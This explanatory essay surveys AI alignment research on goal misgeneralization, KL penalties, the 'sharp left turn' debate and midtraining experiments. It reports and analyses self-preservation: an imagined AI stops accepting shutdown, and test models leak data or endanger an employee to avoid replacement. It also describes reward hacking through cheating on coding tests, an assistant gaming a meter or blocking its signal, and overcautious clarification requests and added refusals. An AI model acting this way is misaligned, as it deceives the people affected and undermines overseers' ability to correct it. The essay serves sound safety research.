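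Even when training includes separating examples, they may also not be enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters attack and shields give protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of that time. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Training had rewarded it for collecting apples and never for picking up a shield, so the examples did contain the information needed to separate the two. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short episodes that training didn't correct the error. Training with 100-step episodes removed the problem.

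That agent changed its own situation by winning. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents changed its situation more drastically, through a self-generated distribution shift. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In versions where a cleared forest never grew back, it still drove the trees extinct, and nothing it learned afterwards could help.

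Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the CoinRun failure. In *CoinRun*, they report that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that always headed right got it in 55.50%. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for. An agent that pursued both goals at once got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person looked at two pictures and picked the right goal, the figure rose to 71.70%, so one bit of human feedback added about six percentage points. They call the problem solvable, which seems optimistic given that the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Their agent also has to encounter the new situations before it can form the right hypotheses.

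Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why rare examples may fail to correct an agent. Suppose a mouse must find cheese that is in the same corner in 99.5% of training mazes, and training stops once the mouse's average score is within 1% of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner can meet that standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the examples that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rarer than the allowed shortfall in score. They add that the theorem shows only that this failure is possible, because it doesn't model inductive bias.

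The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For example, if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps picking mazes where the cheese has moved. Any agent that comes within a small margin of the best result under this scheme will also do so on every mix of mazes from the same collection. In experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they still failed sometimes.

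The guarantee requires that training can include the separating cases and that the reward is correct in them. A wide enough simulator might let an adversary find the valve trick before the assistant does. But the adversary can't supply a separating case with a correct reward if the simulated meter always records correctly or the grader sees only the bill.

The agents in these games also knew nothing about coins, cheese or forests except what they learned from reward. The experiments show that training can lead to bad generalization when almost nothing but inductive bias determines what the agent does in situations the examples leave unsettled. They are weaker evidence about models that have read much of what people have written.

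### Staying close to an imitator

Perhaps the examples need not settle the value of a new option if developers can keep the system close to ordinary human behaviour. A common method is to reward a language model while penalising it for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the base model gives an action probability p and the trained agent always takes it, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. An action with a probability of 1 in 22,000 gives a divergence of about 10 nats.

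Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint is weakest in unprecedented situations. Suppose a person would never take some action, but an imitator of that person can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that matches the imitator, taking the action 0.1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

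Their main theorem assumes an ideal imitator, which considers every computable way of predicting behaviour and gives each one a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and U the agent's reward function. Once E occurs, the theorem states, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest achievable reward (by the imitator's own predictions of the world) at a KL cost of less than about

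d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

apart from a factor for units. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. Here v is the level of reward the policy must beat, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant unrelated to the distance in the earlier bound.

The proof resembles the "grue" problem. Every predictor of human behaviour has a twin, with a slightly longer program, that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Data from before E can't change their relative weights, because both predict it equally well. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, the twin keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent that switches to the twin's behaviour adds only about 14 nats of KL divergence.

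More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens very slowly. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An imitator acting alone would follow the twin about once in a million times. The danger comes from adding a second process that searches for reward, because that search favours exactly this unlikely behaviour. With the second process added, the step from "a bad extension exists" to "training finds it" is much easier to defend. The difference between the two cases also explains how Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, can reject several arguments that pure imitators of humans threaten extinction.

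The theorem implies disaster only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward itself, and the agent is clever enough to find that behaviour. Real networks are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, and may rule out behaviour unlike a human's more firmly than an ideal imitator would.

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a student and trained an agent built on the same model to play the teacher. The agent's reward was higher when another program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5, so by staying silent the agent collected many rewards in a short conversation. With 10 nats, it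 did this only some of the time. A language model acting as judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time, and to the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time.

Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came at the start. After a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence contained at least as large a share of empty turns. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it.

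The experiment supports the mechanism better than the full theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, while incurring little KL penalty. But that behaviour was silence, an option people had already thought of, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether high-reward behaviour is generally simple. Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can fail even without new options when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

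Commenters on a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, disagreed about how much novelty matters. One argued that if we can extrapolate past rewards to a situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that reward extends further, because we could recognise a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would have taken. The reply is convincing for goals whose results people can check. It also makes the problem worse, because the reward still strongly influences the agent when the imitator has little basis for predicting what a person would do.

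Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible predictor assigns to it, and asks for help when too little probability is left. In theory, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator in a practical system. Strictly requiring an agent to stay close to it would also exclude useful options that no person would have tried, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

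## Judging whether good motives carry over to new options

When several rules fit the training examples, what a system does with a new option depends on which rule it took from them. An assistant that cares about dealing honestly with people will reject the meter trick even though nobody labelled it. One that has only learned to avoid the kinds of cheating its graders marked down may see nothing wrong with a new kind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an online essay, draws the same line: developers can check how a model behaves in situations they are able to review, but elsewhere they depend on it behaving well "for the right reasons". ("Motive" below means whatever considerations decide a system's choices. It implies nothing about feelings.)

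Researchers disagree about whether training produces motives that hold up in unfamiliar situations. Pessimists say that *capabilities generalise further than alignment*. They expect a system's skills, such as predicting, planning and inventing, to keep working in situations where its good conduct breaks down. Optimists say the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

### Why skills may outlast good conduct

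The best-known argument for pessimism comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that very capable AI will be lethal. In a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. Questions about how the world works have more or less one right answer, so a mistake, such as the home assistant's false belief about the boiler, keeps causing trouble until the system fixes it. But many different aims are stable, and nothing comparable corrects an aim that fits every tested case and goes wrong only in untested ones.

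In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares describes how this could happen. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so capable systems all develop similar skills. He calls what a system uses those skills for a "free parameter", and says nothing comparable pulls the system towards the aim its developers had in mind.

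Soares imagines a company that trains an AI system in video games, where it learns to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. Then its abilities leap far beyond its training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, the system still avoids wishful thinking as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because that gets in the way of nearly every goal.

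That last step, that growing skill wears down a good motive, is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's that nothing repairs a faulty one. It requires a system that already pursues some long-term goal hard enough to treat its safety training as an obstacle.

The weaker claim is easier to defend. Suppose a quirk in a model's training data has led it to assume that answers involving logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. It relies on this assumption while writing code to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly. The model traces the fault and drops the assumption without help from its developers. Now suppose that training meant to make the model kind also accidentally rewarded it for making users depend on it. The model may well notice this second tendency. But the tendency doesn't make its code or simulations fail, so whether the model drops it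 depends on the model's existing motives.

People likewise try to correct some evolved responses that no longer serve their original function, but not others. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hurts them in a maths exam, so pupils learn to calm themselves down. Contraception defeats the evolutionary function of sexual desire just as thoroughly, but hardly anyone regards that as a fault to correct.

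­This argument leaves out one source of correction.

Whether a family would object to a plan is also a fact about the world, and an assistant can be wrong about it. If the assistant's aim is roughly "do what this family would endorse if they understood it", a mistaken idea of what they would endorse leads to wrong predictions about how they will react, and the assistant can learn from those as it learns about the boiler.

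Pessimists answer that someone first has to get that aim into the system, accurately enough for it to outweigh the other aims. A similar aim, "get the family's approval", fits most of the same examples, but the two favour different actions as soon as the assistant finds a way to win approval by misleading the family. So the argument from reality's feedback needs the further premise that training will rarely produce an aim that refers to people's judgement in the right way, or that such an aim won't last.

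### Contraception and the case against the evolution analogy

Soares's main evidence is human history. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an individual passes on, directly or through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this increased their fitness. Humans eventually became able to reason about fitness, but they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares also points out that clever people are often eager for more accurate beliefs, but almost none want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about descendants.

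This example shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and still produce minds that want something else, and that the difference can stay small until those minds have new options. It is much less clear whether AI training resembles that process.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that natural selection had no way to aim human motives at fitness, because no human had the concept until recently. Language models, however, learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harm" during pretraining, so later training can at least try to aim their motives at those concepts.

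Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further and argues that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, so their learning dies with them. Once humans could teach their children, learning began to accumulate across generations. On Pope's rough figures, a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers don't run a learner for a billion steps, delete it and then adjust its design by one step, so there is no similar body of lost learning for an AI system to start preserving.

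Those figures concern the speed of the leap, but another of Pope's objections matters more for motives. Each person starts learning afresh, and people who love ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Nobody trained a group of people in ancient Africa and then released them into a world with ice cream. In machine-learning terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, so comparing them doesn't show what a single trained system does when it meets new options.

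This is a strong objection to using contraception or ice cream as a direct model of a system whose training has finished. CoinRun is a better model because the researchers trained one agent and then moved the coin.

Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, giving it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. But he accepts that AI systems could speed up their own progress by doing AI research or by gathering and refining their own training data. He considers the data route riskier, because feedback loops could move a system away from human values. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that these are the same mechanisms Pope uses to explain humans' leap in capability. The reply has become more persuasive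 since then. For example, other models wrote most of Olmo 3's demonstrations, though people still chose the training recipe.

### Byrnes's three-part loop

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but he keeps the worry and gives it a different basis. He starts from the way people make open-ended progress. Lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, and they will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, without any new data. Byrnes breaks this down into three parts:

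1. **Generation:** people come up with many ideas.
2. **Selection:** they keep the ones that work or make sense.
3. **Accumulation:** they build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no fixed end point.

Selection can rely on outside evidence, such as an experiment, or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are coherent. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, relied on a built-in simulator that detected checkmate. A proof checker can serve the same purpose in mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no comparable tool, so people in those fields have to depend much more on discernment.

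Byrnes wrote in 2025 that public models did not yet run the whole loop to any significant degree. They could spot a bad idea, but the correction lasted only as long as the conversation, whereas a person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good. In 2026, AI systems went well beyond what people knew in mathematics and cryptography, so his description now looks dated for fields where a program can check the results. These successes are weaker evidence about fields where results can be judged only by discernment, and weaker still about a system that permanently changes itself as it learns.

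The loop matters here because it produces a self-generated distribution shift, in which each round gives the system new ideas and options that become the starting point for the next. According to Byrnes, skills remain useful through this shift because the same methods of inquiry work in any orderly world, as they have in both seventeenth-century physics and modern biotechnology. There is no equally dependable test of whether something is good.

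Even a small chance of losing a good motive matters when it is repeated over many rounds. If a motive has a 99% chance of surviving each round intact, its chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 37%. At 99.9% per round, that chance is about 90%. These figures assume that the rounds are independent and that nobody repairs the motive along the way. Nobody has measured the real failure rate, and it may fall over time if a system that values its motive learns to protect it.

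### Ev and the ice cream

Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about an engineer named Ev, a clever but not all-knowing demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to do about as well as possible at passing on their genes. She can't write that goal into their heads, so she gives them a brain that learns and a set of built-in rewards and penalties. For example, injury hurts, and sweet food tastes good, especially to the hungry. She tests her humans in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design until they do well, and then stops intervening.

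When Ev returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Hardly anyone offers their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, though people would if they wanted above all to spread their genes.

Ev's design is still intact. People have the taste for sugar that she gave them, which suited the foods of ancient Africa, but they have since invented foods that trigger it more strongly. Byrnes sees a pattern in which cultures, as they gain technology, tend to drift towards things that trigger the built-in rewards more strongly and directly. The drift isn't inevitable for any one person, since most people who know that cocaine would feel good still don't want to take it.

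Pope's objection about separate training runs doesn't apply to the story, because Ev corresponds to a programmer who sets the rewards, and her humans keep learning in the world they have changed. The story therefore fits an AI system that keeps learning from fixed rewards after release, but it fits a model with frozen weights much less well. Such a model can discover the equivalent of ice cream, but it won't acquire a lasting taste for it unless its developers train it on the experience.

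Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can check on a system every day, study its internal workings and change its training. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference, but he doubts that people will be able to follow every step once a system runs the whole loop alone. That problem falls under methods for making a system stop and ask.

Another objection is that Ev was careless, since anyone could have predicted that creatures who like sugar would concentrate it. Byrnes replies that this is hindsight. A designer who had seen only fruit and honey might have predicted "sweeter food" but would have had more trouble predicting social media. A prediction as general as "sweeter food" could still help a judge, because it indicates which rewards to worry about.

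### Have humans really abandoned reproduction?

Some people deny that the human case went badly. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that natural selection succeeded, and Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection". As Byrnes summarises their case, people haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. On this view, it would be good news if AI developers did as well as natural selection did.

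The argument is strongest against the claim that a mismatch in aims must end in disaster. Humans don't care about reproductive fitness as such, yet more than eight billion of them are alive. Their drives only roughly match what evolution selected for, but have kept promoting it fairly well even as their options changed enormously.

But the verdict depends on what Ev wanted and when she checks. Most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman that keep a population steady. At a constant 1.5, a population shrinks by about 29% per generation, and only about 3% remains after ten generations. Birth rates may well recover, but checking in 2025 can't settle the matter. Byrnes adds that Ev is fictional, so we can give her any purpose that would have led to the same design. If people replaced their DNA with some sturdier molecule, she might be pleased or horrified, depending on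 the purpose we gave her.

A commenter on Grace's essay raises the more damaging objection that human success at surviving suggests AI systems will also be good at surviving, which is different from doing what their developers wanted. Natural selection favors whatever persists, so its standard is unusually easy to meet. A family that asks for lower bills without cheating anyone wants something more specific, and the assistant can fail to provide it while thriving itself.

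### Why good motives may outlast skills

The optimists' positive argument, which Byrnes credits to Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge, doesn't depend on evolution. People can have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes's example is that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can give a system their preferences at all, those preferences can cover options far beyond its present skills.

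Supporters point out that judging is often easier than producing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding it, and children know what they want long before they can get it. A reward model is often just a language model with a small addition, which suggests that the language model already represents most of what people value. Caution is also simpler for values than for skills. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually lose little, but an engineer who can't tell whether a bridge will stand has to work it out.

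The plague is an easy case, however, because nearly everyone opposes releasing one, for familiar reasons, and any honest description of the plan reveals the problem. Research on dangerous viruses is harder to judge. Byrnes believes that the risk of a catastrophic leak from some of it far outweighs the benefits, yet governments fund it. A system that had faithfully absorbed human preferences would clearly oppose releasing a plague but have mixed views on research that might cause one. Judging an option also isn't always easier than producing it. The web of several thousand energy contracts, for example, may take less effort to generate than to assess.

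Even where the verdict is clear, the argument shows only that a system can know what people would want, which pessimists rarely deny. Soares said in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, because answering well and acting well are different abilities. Byrnes describes the disagreement similarly. Optimists say that a robust wish to be helpful would guide a system across a wide range of situations, and pessimists ask whether the wish is robust.

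A commenter on Byrnes's post offers the optimists a better reason for their view. Ev could give her humans only a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal stories, court decisions and works of moral philosophy, and some developers add a written specification. Byrnes answers that nobody has yet tested such a motive on a system that runs the full loop. That is fair, but his own pessimism is equally untested. He acknowledges this on one central question, whether a system could apply its inventiveness to a technical task without also rethinking how to satisfy its own drives, and calls that step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

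### Rejecting actions instead of sharing every value

Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares too often assume that a system's motives must be exactly right. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong values could lead to a nearly worthless world if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit. But he thinks developers should build a system that follows instructions, rather than one they would trust to optimise the whole future. The system also needs to reliably refuse certain kinds of action, such as deceiving its overseers, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

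Such a refusal concerns the action itself. A person who refuses to lie on principle will not lie now, even to prevent themselves from telling five lies later. They rule out dishonest actions and choose among the rest on grounds other than honesty.

In the heating table, a filter can improve the flawed assistant's choice without improving how it ranks the options. With a firm refusal to cheat suppliers, the assistant picks early heating instead of the meter trick, and early heating is also the best option for everyone affected.

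Carlsmith argues that the filter doesn't have to match human concepts exactly. Suppose a system cares about "schmonesty", which agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An assistant's version might rule out false statements and rigged readings but allow silence about a supplier's mistake in the family's favour. That assistant would still reject the meter trick. Two honest people can also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous.

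Carlsmith compares this with image recognition. A program that sorts cat pictures may work in a way unfamiliar to people and misclassify specially altered images, but still sort ordinary new pictures well. Drawing the most catlike image possible would require a far more accurate representation of a cat. He believes that refusing bad actions resembles sorting more than drawing. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but no equally good arguments that slightly wrong standards for refusing do.

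This is a useful shift in the dispute, because it replaces a demand for perfect values with a narrower one.

 It leaves open how well a filter copes when the system behind it is searching for a way through.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment researchers call this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*, or nearest unblocked neighbour. If a rule forbids one harmful way for a system to achieve its goal, the system may use the most similar way that the rule doesn't cover.

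Suppose the assistant refuses to make the meter record too little. It then discovers that the supplier estimates the bill from last year's use whenever the meter's radio signal fails. Last winter was mild, so the assistant blocks the signal during a cold spell to lower the bill. The meter still records correctly, and the assistant has told nobody anything false. An assistant that refuses only to "falsify readings" could carry out this plan, but one that refuses to "deceive the supplier" probably would not.

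The more harmful options a system finds, the more likely a filter is to let at least one through. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts one harmful option in 1,000, and the system prefers each of those harmful options to anything harmless. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the n harmful options the system finds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Harmful options found | Chance that at least one gets through |
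|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The cat analogy is weakest here. A planner that ranks options by their results and discards the ones it must refuse will tend to choose options that the filter wrongly lets through, even if it isn't searching for them. Its choices are therefore more like the specially altered images than like ordinary new pictures, which aren't selected in a way that favors the program's errors.

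On the other hand, a filter's mistakes are probably not independent. An assistant that has understood why cheating the supplier is wrong will reject thousands of variations for the same reason. If the filter either made every possible mistake or made none, the chance of a mistake would stay at 0.1% however many options the system found. A broad reason that the system applies well is therefore a much better filter than a long list of forbidden acts.

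Carlsmith takes the worry seriously. He notes that even a system with impeccable human principles might find a route to power that technically respects them. He expects the danger to be greatest when a system has so many routes that blocking some of them makes little difference. He wants developers to shape the system's motives and also limit its opportunities, which in the table means keeping n small.

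A refusal also needs the right weight. If it is too weak, a large enough gain outweighs it, as with the assistant that put only a slight penalty on false readings and still ranked the meter trick first. If it is absolute, the system may focus excessively on the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite weights. A system's understanding of the world may also change so much that its old concept of lying no longer clearly applies, and a system that never lies might build another system that does.

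Yudkowsky and Soares expect the leap to dangerous situations to be especially large. In material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it was smarter and had more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase a system's abilities while it has no real opportunity to do harm, then train and test it again at the new level before giving it such an opportunity. That would narrow the gap for options that developers can stage, but the tests would not cover options they haven't thought of. Carlsmith still finds the prospect of depending on superhuman systems with poorly understood motives "extremely scary".

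### What would count against each position

Soares expects AI systems to look well behaved until their abilities take off, so most of the evidence people could gather beforehand won't change his mind, which he admits is awkward. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could, and perhaps so could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance which levels. When experiments suggested that good behaviours tend to occur together, If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* called this a positive update, "albeit a minor one".

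Carlsmith complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. It is reasonable to react more strongly to bad behaviour, but not to ignore good behaviour. Suppose pessimists give a 90% chance that a present-day model passes some test of conduct, and optimists give 99%. A failure shifts the odds towards the pessimists by a factor of 10, while a pass shifts them towards the optimists by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. However, twenty independent passes would shift the odds towards the optimists by a factor of nearly 7.

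| Position | Premise it needs | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: skills outlast good conduct | Training rarely gives a system a lasting aim that respects people's judgement | Systems far beyond their training, with real chances to do harm, keep refusing harmful options without fresh correction |
| Byrnes: open-ended learning unsettles motives | New ideas change what a system wants faster than people can correct it | Systems learn alone for long periods and transform their methods, but their choices in a varied set of moral cases stay the same |
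| Pope: evolution is a poor guide | Improvements in skill leave earlier alignment training largely intact | A routine improvement in skill makes an established alignment method useless |
| Optimists: good conduct outlasts skills | A system's knowledge of what people want governs its actions | Models correctly judge a new option to be harmful and take it anyway |
| Carlsmith: reliable refusal is enough | Small errors in what a system refuses rarely let through catastrophic actions | Models with excellent records regularly find harmful plans just outside what they refuse |

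Developers can look for the last three kinds of observation now. Pope proposed one such test, which is to pick an alignment method and a capability advance at random, combine them, and measure whether the method still works. His lists of eight methods and eleven advances give 88 pairs. He expected some interference that ordinary engineering could fix. The observations that would count against Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes are harder to get, because they require systems capable enough to be dangerous if the pessimists are right.

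## Testing carry-over in present models

Developers can measure carry-over by deliberately leaving some options out of training and then offering them to the finished model. How much a judge can learn from this test depends mainly on which options the developers leave out.

### Leaving out whole kinds of option

Suppose the home assistant's developers have 1,000 labelled cases, 100 of which involve meters. If they set aside a tenth of the cases at random for testing, about 10 meter cases go into the test and about 90 stay in training. A good score shows only that the assistant can handle cases like those it has seen. To find out whether its honesty carries over to meters, they have to train it without any of the 100 meter cases and then test it on those.

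Pretraining complicates this, because the pretraining data includes text about meter fraud even if a model's developers never mention it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reduced the problem by inventing a world in which their models assigned crews to trading voyages under a charter with seven clauses. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the clauses, and the researchers tested the models on the other two.

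Tests should also differ from the training examples by varying amounts. Google DeepMind trained its model Gemini 3 Flash on single questions that called for difficult advice, then chose four tests that each differed from this in a known way. In one, the model played a therapist whose client, played by another model, had escalating delusions. In another, it had tools and a target it could reach only by breaking rules. In the other two, it faced a threat to its autonomy or an auditor that changed tactics over five turns. If a model fails only when it has tools, its developers know to investigate how it behaves with them.

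Tests need to measure skill and conduct separately, since a model that can no longer use its tools can't misuse them. When some of Google DeepMind's training damaged its model's abilities, the company had to work out whether the model had refused to take an action or had been unable to.

Suppose the home assistant is tested in 200 runs in a simulated flat. In 150 runs it never discovers the meter trick, in 40 it discovers the trick and rejects it, and in 10 it uses it. It cheats in 5% of all runs, but in 20% of the 50 runs where it discovers the trick. If the next version discovers the trick every time and is no more honest, it will cheat in 20% of all runs. A developer who reports only the 5% rate won't expect that increase.

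Asking a model about its values doesn't replace either measurement. Google DeepMind's early models could list their intended values before they reliably acted on them.

### Teaching the principles first

In the cheese experiment, the documents a model read before fine-tuning determined which value it learned from identical examples. Li and colleagues call the method *model spec midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They also tested it on more serious conduct, fine-tuning models on short conversations and then giving them a very different job, running a company's email. In this test, the model discovers that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

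Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Explanations also helped with a failure that matters for new options, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases when the documents gave only rules, 12% when they added detailed sub-rules, and 2% when they explained the values behind the rules.

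The advantage of midtraining may not last as the amount of fine-tuning grows. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, one of the two models did about as well without midtraining. By then, misconduct was close to zero with or without it, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods. The test also covers an unlabelled option rather than a new one, because leaking data to keep a job is an old idea.

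In a harder test of the method, Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit.

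Those 164 examples were the only ones that separated the two motives, so their large effect makes sense. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had a similarly large effect in the right direction. A few separating examples can apparently override a great deal of explanation, which helps only if the graders judged those examples correctly. The altered model also discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

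The two omitted clauses are more relevant to new options. When trained on perfect examples of the other five, the model followed the omitted clauses 19% of the time if it had read nothing about the charter and 53% of the time if it had read documents about it. In a smaller model the figures were 26% and 37%. Some of the documents contained stories of models obeying those two clauses, and when the researchers replaced these stories with general descriptions, the gain from reading the documents shrank. In a second invented setting, a fictional programming language, models followed the omitted rules less and less as fine-tuning went on.

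This is discouraging for unconceived options, because nobody can write a story about a model handling one correctly, and developers can only describe the principle. But Baines and colleagues knew the rules they omitted, so strictly speaking they too tested unlabelled options rather than unconceived ones. They ran most conditions only once, in a simple setting, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones copied in the study.

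The kind of later training also matters. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning used imitation, but by only 8 when it used reward. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) measured how the effect fades with distance. The researchers midtrained one model on stories about AI systems that behave well and another on stories about systems that behave badly. A third model received neither set of stories. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

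| Test | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the stories | Clear, in the expected order |
| Realistic conversations | Little between good and bad stories on most tests; on one, the model with bad stories behaved better |
| Tasks with tools and several steps | No significant difference on average |

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found that neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. OpenAI's models never got the demonstrations of good conduct. Google DeepMind, which used both stages, found that demonstrations improved conduct on all four of its tests and that midtraining improved it on most of them.

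Google DeepMind also saw a lesson carry over too far. It gave its model examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?"

### Rewarding good conduct in one field

The strongest evidence that good conduct carries over comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for scoring the answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers also trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation but only on ordinary data.

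The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of conduct and of usefulness in health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and the losses were statistically significant on three.

In a stricter version, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, which might teach a model, for example, to admit that it can't verify a medical study. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, though it still cheated often. The result initially surprised the researchers.

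Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations:

- **Different topics.** They trained another model on the same trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It made no significant gains on the ten tests they compared, while trait training made seven. So the reward mattered, not just the subject matter.
- **More refusals.** The trait-trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of cases on the conduct tests against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats against 1.5%. Where both models answered, though, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.
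- **Lost or gained skill.** It did at least as well on every test of ability. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5% to 76.2%.
- **Recognising tests.** It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations. The average gain on those was only 3.6 points, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

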